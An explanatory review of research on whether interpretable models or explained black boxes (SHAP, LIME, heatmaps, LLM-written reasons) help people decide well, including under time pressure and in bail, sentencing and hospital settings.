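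Despite these guarantees, SHAP values don't show what would happen if a fact changed. A clerk who sees 38.2 points for 3 missed payments might assume that each one adds 12.7 points. Correcting the record to 2 would then appear to lower the risk to 52%, and the bank would still refuse the loan. But the network gives 45%, and the bank would approve it. The average also hides that missed payments raise the risk more when debts are high.

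SHAP software often treats features as independent to save computation. It may then test combinations that rarely occur, such as a patient who uses an asthma inhaler but does not have asthma, and the model's output for such a patient may mean little.

For a weighted sum with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Someone who can read the formula hardly needs SHAP to work that out. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

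### Are these explanations faithful?

Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than a black box must be wrong about it in some cases. The LIME formula does not match the network's output even for the applicant it explains. SHAP matches that output exactly, but many different networks could produce the same three values, so it is fairer to call SHAP incomplete than false.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features LIME should find. On average, it found more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME can pick out the right features, but it doesn't show that LIME weights them correctly or works as well on a deep network.

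In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer published a broader test, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reasoned that if an explanation describes a model, they should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they explained many past cases and averaged each feature's values within 20 ranges, which gave one curve per feature. They then predicted new cases by adding up the curves, without fitting the result to the outcomes. They did the same with LIME, on 13 real datasets and four types of black box.

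The table shows how well several predictors did on yes-or-no outcomes, measured by AUC as in the pneumonia study. AUC is how often a predictor ranks a "yes" case above a "no" case, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes, on average | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |
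| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer say this evidence leans against Rudin but does not settle the debate. An organisation could keep the black box's accuracy, and the SHAP curves would convey almost as much about the task as an additive model does.

But the black box's 0.017 advantage over the additive model comes from interactions between features, which curves for single features can't show. So when the black box is right and an additive model would have been wrong, the explanation will tend to leave out the reason. That is awkward for an operator, because those are the cases that justify using a black box.

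Two models with similar AUCs can still disagree about individual people. When Selbæk and Hammer compared the rebuilt predictions with the black boxes' own, the SHAP version accounted for 80% of the variation and the LIME version for 54%. Rescaling the curves raised these figures to 82% and 76%. Curves made directly from the black boxes' predictions, without SHAP or LIME, reached 78% after the same rescaling. Much of SHAP's score therefore reflects broad trends that a very simple summary would also capture.

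The researchers left out one dataset because another kind of curve reproduced one black box so badly there that the error dominated the averages. Leaving it out makes the averages easier to interpret but hides a failure that an operator might face.

No person read any of these explanations. Selbæk and Hammer point out that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be useless in practice. Their test also pools explanations from hundreds of cases, while a clerk usually sees the explanation for one.

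### A refused loan explained in three ways

In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) found that participants learned more from a full points score than from explanations of a black box. He asked 400 adults in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group got no explanation, and another saw the points score behind the decision. A small neural network made the decision for the other two groups. One of these saw the SHAP importance of each feature, and the other saw how far the loan's size or length would have to change to reverse the refusal.

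Participants then answered two questions on each of three topics. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of 2.

| Topic | No explanation | Points score | SHAP | Changes that would reverse the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this fact help or hurt the application? | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Which new loan request would have a better chance? | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
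| What if another fact were different? | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

SHAP did best on the first topic, which it describes most directly. In Bell and colleagues' experiment, people with SHAP charts were also good at naming a model's most important feature. But SHAP barely helped people choose a better loan request, although those who saw it felt significantly more able to do so than people with no explanation.

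People who saw no explanation probably scored low because one of the correct answers was to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,500, and most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get. The experiment is therefore a rare test of whether people can predict a model that behaves in a surprising way. The points score helped them predict it, as the negative weight on asthma could have helped a doctor reading the pneumonia model.

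The group that saw which changes would reverse the refusal did worse on questions about other facts than the group with no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the explanation drew their attention to the loan's size and length. The points score had an advantage because it contained the answers to all six questions. A bank could supply the missing answers for a black box by letting applicants try different requests. The experiment covered only one refusal, and its participants were applicants, not officials deciding whether to trust the algorithm.

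### Explanations for wrong recommendations

A persuasive explanation can raise people's accuracy without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 8 times in 10, and an explanation persuades people to accept ten more of its outputs. They gain two correct decisions if they would have got 6 of those cases right themselves, and none if they would have got 8 right.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used AI systems about as accurate as the participants. On three datasets, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

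Professionals can have the same problem. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five specialists had rated each drug 0, 0.5 or 1 for each patient. The researchers simulated machine-learning recommendations and made one in three wrong.

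| Situation | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendations, all explanation types | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong, with a list of four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong, with prescribing rules of thumb | 0.327 |

Clinicians made significantly worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with the short list of facts than when they had no recommendation. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the list was easy to read but contained too little information. This is plausible, but much of the drop came from the wrong recommendation alone, which lowered the average score to 0.298. The further drop to 0.262 with the list could be due to chance, since the researchers found no significant differences between the types of explanation.

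The clinicians also made little use of good advice. The simulated system alone would have scored 0.667, while clinicians who saw its recommendations averaged 0.356, almost exactly the same as without them. Explanations did not significantly change how clinicians responded to correct recommendations either.

Language models can now write reasons for a prediction in ordinary sentences. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) tested such reasons with 320 people, who predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

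The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy. People who read the neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the model was wrong.

GPT-4o is now old, but after comparing its explanations with those of newer models, Marusich and colleagues don't expect newer models to produce very different results. GPT-4o's explanations also differ from SHAP's. The model gave its answer and then wrote a reason for it, which may not describe how it reached the answer. A language model can instead put SHAP values into words. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier study by Martens and colleagues in which such explanations greatly improved people's understanding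 of a model but did not change how often they agreed with it.

### Heatmaps in a factory and on X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which explanations improved the decisions of experienced workers. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. They had at most 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image, and typically took about five. All saw a quality score from an AI system. Half were also meant to see a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the board that the system flagged as possibly faulty. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with the same kinds of help.

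The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that people caught and the share of sound items that they passed.

| Measure | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct outputs that people followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
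| Wrong outputs that people overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps improved balanced accuracy significantly in both experiments and did not slow people down. In the factory, they helped workers follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones. The radiologists, however, overruled fewer wrong outputs when they had heatmaps. They improved because they followed the system more often when it was right, mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Both groups of radiologists caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions.

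The figures for wrong outputs depend on very few images. Judging from the system's reported accuracy, it misjudged only 5 of the 200 circuit boards and 5 of the 50 X-rays. The factory result is encouraging, but a different set of five mistakes might have been much harder to spot.

A heatmap probably works well on a circuit board because a worker can see whether a component is missing from the coloured area. A lung lesion is harder to confirm by eye, which may be why the radiologists did not get better at overruling errors. A loan clerk who reads that debts added 16 points has nothing similar to check, since the applicant has not yet repaid or defaulted. The sparrow experiment fits this account, because people could check the photograph for each trait the model reported.

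Heatmaps also show people where to look, which a score does not. Senoner and colleagues did not compare heatmaps with a plain arrow pointing to the same spot, so the benefit may come from directing attention rather than from explaining the model, though the difference may not matter to a factory manager.

The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that people did better with AI than without it in 76 of 87 comparisons, but that explanations and statements of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

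### When an explained black box is the better choice

The need for added explanations is clearest with images. A hospital that reads X-rays usually has no interpretable model accurate enough to replace its deep network, so it has to choose between using the network with heatmaps and using it without them. It could also use a concept bottleneck model if experts can name the traits that matter and the hospital has images labelled with them.

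Explanations also help people who have time to examine a black box before anyone relies on it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible basis for its predictions. After they saw the parts of each image that LIME highlighted, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group that looked at the images twice without explanations, but the change is large.

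In another experiment with LIME, people without training in machine learning improved a model that classified texts as Christian or atheist. The model was right 94% of the time on its original test data but only 57% on new web pages, because it relied on accidental clues such as the word "Posting" in message headers. Participants read LIME's explanations and marked words that the model should ignore. Three rounds of this took less than 11 minutes in total and produced models that did much better on the new pages.

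An explained black box needs a larger advantage in accuracy to be worth using when the data are tables of meaningful features. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, the additive model's AUC was 0.017 lower than the black box's, but its curves are the actual calculation. A mental health programme with only 200 places might still choose the black box if it found 20 more people in need. The programme should then let caseworkers enter corrected facts and rerun the model to get the exact new output. In the loan example, a clerk who tried to work out the new output from the SHAP values would have refused the wrong applicant.

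Before choosing, the programme could give some caseworkers the additive model and others the explained black box, and count the correct decisions in each group. John-Mathews compared the two approaches only on understanding, and the other experiments compared explained black boxes with unexplained ones. The trial should include enough black-box mistakes to show whether the explanations help people catch them, and five are too few.

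## What changes when the operator is short of time?

In most experiments, people under time pressure work faster and make somewhat worse use of AI advice. A simple model can ease the pressure because operators can learn it before the first case arrives. But no experiment appears to directly test whether hurried operators do better with an interpretable model or a black box.

### Learning a model before the shift

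An operator needs time to learn how a model works and time to judge each case with it, but only the judging keeps a patient or applicant waiting. A clerk can learn the loan tree when work is slow, and an hour of learning spread over 720 applications comes to 5 seconds per application.

Operators can learn a small tree or a points score in advance because the same few rules apply to every case. A clerk who knows that 3 missed payments always mean a refusal does not have to work it out again. Operators can learn much less about a deep network in advance. The network trained on FICO's credit data applied nearly one formula per borrower, so studying one borrower's formula would hardly help with the next. An added explanation, such as a SHAP chart, is also new for each case, so the operator has to read it while the case is waiting. Still, staff can learn some things about a black box beforehand,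 including which features it uses, how often it is wrong and what scores to expect for familiar cases.

A few minutes of practice may not be enough for people to use a decision tree quickly or from memory. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), people took about 31 seconds on average to follow a tree for one case, and average times in the first and last quizzes differed by only about 2 seconds. In the mushroom experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people who had practised with a tree did much worse once it was no longer on the screen. A hospital would therefore have to train its staff for longer or keep the tree in view.

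People may learn bad habits under time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested 159 people on puzzles in alternating blocks, with and without timers. Once people had worked with a timer, they stayed fast in later blocks without one. The researchers suggest that people learn a quick way of doing the task and keep using it, even if it makes them less accurate. Staff who first use a model on a busy shift might likewise learn to skip the checks.

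### Trees that can stop at every question

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied fast-and-frugal trees, a kind of decision tree that suits people in a hurry. The user answers one question at a time. At least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision, and both answers to the last question do. With ten questions, such a tree has only 11 end points, compared with 1,024 for a full tree. The loan tree is fast-and-frugal because 3 missed payments lead straight to a refusal and, for everyone else, low debts lead straight to an approval.

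A well-known example comes from the physicians Lee Green and David Mehr, who studied a Michigan hospital in the 1990s. Its doctors had to decide which patients with a suspected heart attack should go to the coronary care unit. The tree has three questions:

1. Does the heart's electrical trace show a change in a section called the ST segment? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, use an ordinary bed.
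3. If it is, does the patient have any one of a few other warning signs, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, choose coronary care, and otherwise an ordinary bed.

A patient with an ST change goes to coronary care after one question. A patient with a normal trace who mainly complains of breathlessness gets an ordinary bed after two. A patient with a normal trace, chest pain and an earlier heart attack goes to coronary care after three. If 30 of every 100 patients left the tree at the first question, 40 at the second and 30 at the third, the doctor would answer an average of two questions per patient.

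The order of the questions affects which mistakes the tree makes. If the doctor asked about chest pain first and gave everyone without it an ordinary bed, a breathless patient with an ST change would miss coronary care. Asking about the ST segment first protects that patient but may send more healthy people to coronary care. Stopping early also means that later facts can't outweigh earlier ones, as they can in a weighted sum.

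In Green and Mehr's data, the tree caught a larger share of the heart attacks than the hospital's doctors did, with fewer false alarms. It also did better on both measures than a logistic regression that doctors applied with a probability chart and a pocket calculator. The study was small and took place at one hospital, and emergency departments now also use blood tests that the tree leaves out. In *FFTrees*, Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) tested fast-and-frugal trees on ten real datasets and found that they predicted about as well as regression and random forests. Boosted trees and pretrained networks now beat both methods on most benchmark tables, so a three-question tree would probably be somewhat less accurate than these newer models.

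### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how a time limit affects experts who use a black box. Twenty-eight pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the images again with help from a deep network that detects and classifies cells. They saw the network's estimate, its markings on the cells and some typical examples as an explanation. In each round, they worked against a 10-second countdown for half the images.

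The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the network's estimate, using a variant of the weight of advice from the apartment experiments:

weight given to advice = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the network outputs 60%, and the pathologist then settles on 40%. The weight is 20 / (20 + 20) = 0.5. As before, 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

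The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In the example, this would move the final answer from about 39% to about 42%. The formula also counts movement away from the advice, but a separate analysis that accounted for direction found a similar rise, from 0.41 to 0.48. Hurrying may also have made people's first estimates less consistent. Those estimates would then predict the final ones less well, which could explain some of the increase even if nobody trusted the network more.

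The network improved the pathologists' accuracy overall, so relying on it more under the countdown was not necessarily a mistake. Under the countdown, their average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the network, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. The experiment did not establish that the network helped more when time was short.

When pathologists had been right alone and then followed the network to a wrong answer, their average error was larger under the countdown. "Right" here meant being on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one type of genetic test. These changes from right to wrong occurred in 19 of 280 judgements, or 7%, both with and without the countdown. The average error in these cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 cases in each group, the size of that difference is uncertain.

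### When the advice comes first

In a second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people spent 20 minutes on puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle came with a list of rules linking symptoms to medicines. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Its explanation gave one intermediate symptom behind the recommendation, which people could check against the rules. Some participants saw clocks on the screen, including one showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

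The table shows average scores, with half credit for a second-best medicine. "Poor advice" includes second-best and wrong recommendations.

| AI help | Score without / with clocks | Seconds per puzzle without / with clocks | Poor advice followed without / with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice shown immediately | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

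Time pressure significantly increased overreliance when people saw the advice immediately. Asking people to answer before seeing the advice reduced overreliance under time pressure, but it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and did not significantly improve the score. In 20 minutes, a person would complete about 29 puzzles with immediate advice and about 22 if they had to answer first, which at the average scores comes to roughly 22 and 17 points. A hospital with a long queue might therefore prefer immediate advice, unless a wrong decision does much more harm than a delay.

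The best time to show advice may depend on the person. The researchers split participants into two groups by how often they followed poor advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who followed it more often scored 55% with immediate advice and 70% when they had to answer first. The others were about as accurate either way, and faster with immediate advice. People's tendency to follow poor advice was fairly stable over the 20 minutes, so software could in principle identify who should answer before seeing advice. This was an exploratory analysis, and nobody has shown that the approach works with trained staff.

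### Which part of the decision is rushed

A deadline can shorten the time people have to study a case or to reconsider after seeing an AI's advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI suggestion and could then revise their answer. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating counts. The experiment did not compare interpretable models with black boxes.

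People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having longer to study the case first depended on the task. People tended to keep their first answers, so giving them little time for the final decision would leave little chance for good advice to change those answers.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw the AI's prediction at the start and, when given more time, moved further away from its mistakes. This seems to contradict the pathology result, but the order of events was different. Both results fit the idea that hurried people stay close to the first answer they have, whether their own or the AI's. The pathologists had given their own estimates two weeks earlier, so in the second round the network's number was probably the freshest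 in their minds.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) found a less consistent pattern. They asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from a classifier that used the words in the review. Some people saw only the advice, some also saw words highlighted by LIME, and others read a reason written by ChatGPT. In one condition, people had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn a bonus.

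Under this limit, people who saw LIME's highlights or ChatGPT's reasons became less likely to fix their mistakes when the advice was correct, and more likely to abandon correct answers when it was wrong. This decline in their use of advice was significant only for ChatGPT's reasons, which had improved it when there was no time limit. Staying with a first answer can explain the missed corrections, but not the increase in abandoned correct answers.

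Participants took about 20 seconds per review with the time limit, compared with 30 without it, so most had time to spare. Haduong and Smith attribute the worse performance to rushing. Seeing a clock may therefore cause part of the harm, which a hospital could reduce by hiding any countdown that staff don't need.

### Trauma doctors who decide before the advice arrives

The experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues comes closer to a real emergency. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other trauma staff heard recorded reports on 12 injured children, based on real cases, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had 30 more seconds after it ended.

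In some cases, participants had no AI help. In others, a display collected the findings as the report gave them and highlighted abnormal ones. A fuller version added risk predictions and recommendations at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the AI. They took its risk predictions from Bayesian models, which combine the evidence into a probability, and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

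People made significantly more accurate decisions with the fuller display than with no help. Their odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 55% chance of being right to about 69%. The display without recommendations produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. Neither display changed how long people took.

The recommendations may not explain all of the gain in accuracy. In about a third of the decisions for which the system had a recommendation, the participant had moved on before it appeared. Answers that people chose while the report was still playing were right 64% of the time in cases with the fuller display and 55% with the simpler one, although both displays contained the same information at that point. Differences between the cases or between the people who answered early may explain part of this gap.

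A hospital that wants a model's advice to influence fast decisions has to provide it early, when the model has less information and is more likely to be wrong. Every case in this experiment had a time limit, so the results show how experts used the displays under time pressure but not how that pressure changed their behaviour.

### How long explanations take to read

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, timed people as they read three forms of explanation. In the data they analysed, 283 participants predicted which Portuguese university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. After allowing for other factors, the researchers compared the time people spent on the final choice with the time they took when the suggestion had no explanation:

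| Explanation | Time compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Influential facts highlighted in the student's record | 1.9 times |
| Bar chart of the facts' influence | 3.2 times |
| Text describing the same influence | 4.0 times |

The bar charts and text showed SHAP explanations of a linear model. For the highlights, the researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves and calculated how well each fact fitted the answer. Comparing the reading times therefore does not isolate the effect of format, although text naturally takes longer to read than colours on a table people have already studied.

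People who got bar charts or text were much more likely to change their minds when the AI disagreed with them, but the extra time did not clearly help them tell good advice from bad. Among people with no AI experience who read the text, 77% switched when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. People with AI experience did better with text, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong.

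Many participants hardly read the explanations. They spent less than 5 seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 45% of cases. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants did not follow it. That case was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. In general, people spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. Software could therefore show a full explanation only after a disagreement, though it would have to ask for the operator's own answer first.

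Other explanations add little or no time, including the heatmaps that Senoner and colleagues tested. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports no meaningful delay from adding an explanation to a prediction about income or rearrest. People took 1.6 seconds longer on the income cases than on the rearrest cases, probably because each income case listed more facts. When Marusich and colleagues tested reasons written by GPT-4o, only the extremely persuasive ones slowed people down much. A short reading time can mean that an explanation is easy to understand, as the heatmaps probably were, or that people skipped it.

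Thinking for longer doesn't guarantee a better decision either. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had 52 people diagnose invented creatures from images, with suggestions from a deep network. People who believed that more money was at stake and the disease was more serious took longer when they had the network's suggestions, but followed the wrong ones more often. Johnson suggests that they became less sure of their own judgement and deferred to the network. Extra time may therefore help only if the operator can use it to check something in the case or the model.

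### The missing experiment

A direct test would give some operators an interpretable model and others a black box, and vary the time each group had. The closest experiments changed the explanation instead of the model. Haduong and Smith used one classifier throughout. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People had either 25 or 12 seconds and saw either more or less information about the advice.

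Extra information about the advice made people more accurate at deciding when to accept it, and a shorter time limit made them less accurate. The extra information did not cancel the harm from the shorter limit. This suggests that such information can still help an operator in a hurry, but it doesn't necessarily give them a model they can work through.

Neither the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues nor the worksheet experiment varied the time allowed. In the worksheet experiment, some people needed more than 30 minutes for a tiny network. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) predicts that a time limit would turn slower reading into more errors, but this prediction is about how well people follow a model, not whether they notice its mistakes.

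The missing experiment should let people learn the interpretable model before the timed task begins. If they first saw a decision tree with 12 seconds left, the results would include the time spent learning it, but a nurse who uses the same tree every day needs to learn it only once. The first version could give the interpretable and black-box groups identical predictions, so that any difference between them came from being able to read the model. A second version could use each model's own predictions, because a hospital choosing between the models would also have to accept any difference in accuracy.

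## What happens when simple scores are used in courts and hospitals?

Judges who receive a simple risk score change some of their decisions, but studies in Wisconsin and Virginia found no clear fall in crime as a result. In hospitals, there is better evidence on how accurately simple scores predict than on whether they improve care. Almost no field study has given the same professionals both a readable model and an opaque one, so the results depend on much more than the type of model.

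### Points at a bail hearing

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points score for judges who decide whether an arrested person must pay bail to go home before trial. Dozens of American jurisdictions use it. From nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record, it gives a score of 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for the risk of a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists all the points. Those for a new arrest are:

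| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

A total of 0 gives a score of 1, a total of 1 or 2 gives a score of 2, and the score continues to rise by one for every two points, up to 6 for totals of 9 to 13. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting who has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one recent missed court date. The total is 2 for age, 3 for the pending charge, and 1 each for the conviction and the missed date, which makes 7 and gives a score of 5. If a lawyer shows that the court has already dismissed the other charge, the total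 drops to 4 and the score to 3.

Each jurisdiction also writes its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail. The judge receives the scores, the nine facts, the events in the person's record that those facts are based on, and the recommendation, so the model is easier to check than most in official use.

### The trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official called a commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners and the lawyers on both sides saw the PSA in a randomly selected half of hearings. Commissioners also had to consider factors the score leaves out, such as the defendant's ties to the community (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

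The score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations, according to the final results reported to the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024). Among people with a score of 5 for new arrests, like the shoplifter, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner could see the PSA and 58% when they could not. Most of the difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing where the commissioner called the choice "a close call" and followed the PSA.

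The changes had no detectable effect on outcomes. In cases with the PSA, 28% of people committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in cases without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The score may have sorted people poorly in Dane County, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail itself may also have little effect. The researchers estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If commissioners changed 13% of their decisions and those people were spread evenly among the cases, the rate of new offences would change by less than one percentage point.

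A score could still help by sparing people cash bail they don't need. Researchers can't count those people directly, because nobody knows how someone who got cash bail would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, solved this problem using the trial's random assignment. Both halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose that share is N in every 100, and commissioners give signature bonds to 60 of those N people without the score and 62 with it. Unnecessary cash bail then falls from N − 60 to N − 62, a drop of two whatever N is.

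When the researchers applied this method to interim data from the trial, they found no significant change in mistakes of either kind. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when they did not see it and about 75% when they did. Seeing it did not clearly make them better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

Following every recommendation would have been worse, because the PSA was harsher than the commissioners and would have led to more unnecessary bail. Replacing the commissioner with a large language model also gave worse results. How much this matters depends on how bad a person considers each mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that, when the outcome is missed court dates, commissioners deciding alone were clearly preferable to the PSA alone if one unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrongly granted signature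 bond.

The trial may have understated the score's effect because the same commissioners handled cases with and without the PSA. A readable score makes this bias more likely, since a commissioner who had learned that a pending charge counts for 3 points could apply that knowledge when the score was hidden. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' responses to a trial's design can bias its estimates.

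### The same score in Utah

A second trial, in four Utah counties, tested the PSA with judges who decide from an online file without a hearing. The file contains the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and, in half the cases, the PSA. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests.

Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended. Judging from the figures in the paper, in cases where the PSA's recommendation was release without bail, they set cash bail about 80% of the time when they couldn't see the recommendation and about 72% of the time when they could. Seeing the recommendation therefore made them more lenient on average.

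Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad one considers bail itself to be. The worse Imai and colleagues assumed it to be, the more often they found that the decisions made with the PSA were better.

They also point out a limit that applies to any risk score, readable or not. Suppose two people each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released. Bail would keep one of them out of trouble and make no difference to the other, but they get the same score. A judge who can follow every step of the PSA's arithmetic still can't tell from the score which person bail would help.

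### Virginia's judges and young defendants

Virginia introduced a statewide points score in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. It was meant to keep the 25% with the lowest risk out of jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points on a worksheet. If the total is low enough, they tick a box on the cover sheet labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A judge who wants to see the total has to turn to a later page.

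Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the score, but found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In the 2019 version of the paper, they compared people who scored just below the cutoff for a recommended alternative punishment with people who scored just above it, since the two groups are otherwise much alike. Those with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations, and they appeared to use the score less over time.

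Defendants' ages explained much of the gap between the score and the sentences. Young people reoffend more often, so they get more points. Judges have long been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. After courts introduced the score, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

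The judges may have understood the score and disagreed with its aim. A clearer display would not have resolved such a disagreement, and a more accurate model might not have helped much either. Stevenson and Doleac's own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although it could still sort many defendants into higher and lower risk.

Judges were more often lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. This was one reason racial gaps widened in the courts that responded most to the score, though the researchers found no sign that it widened gaps across the state. A readable score helps a court notice this pattern in its records, but it does not stop judges from overruling the score more readily for one group.

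### A seizure score in intensive care

Some critically ill patients have seizures without visible movement, which staff can detect only with an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The 2HELPS2B score estimates which patients are likely to have one. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* describes the score's six items, which are the patient's history of seizures and five patterns in the EEG.

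A patient gets 1 point each for a past seizure, isolated spikes, any repeating pattern faster than two cycles a second, certain types of repeating pattern, and extra features that make such a pattern look more like a seizure. Very brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity add 2 points. A patient with a past seizure and isolated spikes scores 2, which means a risk of about 27%, compared with about 5% for a score of 0.

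A doctor can add up this score in seconds and easily check the sum. But someone first has to recognise the patterns in the EEG, which takes training, and the formula doesn't make that easier.

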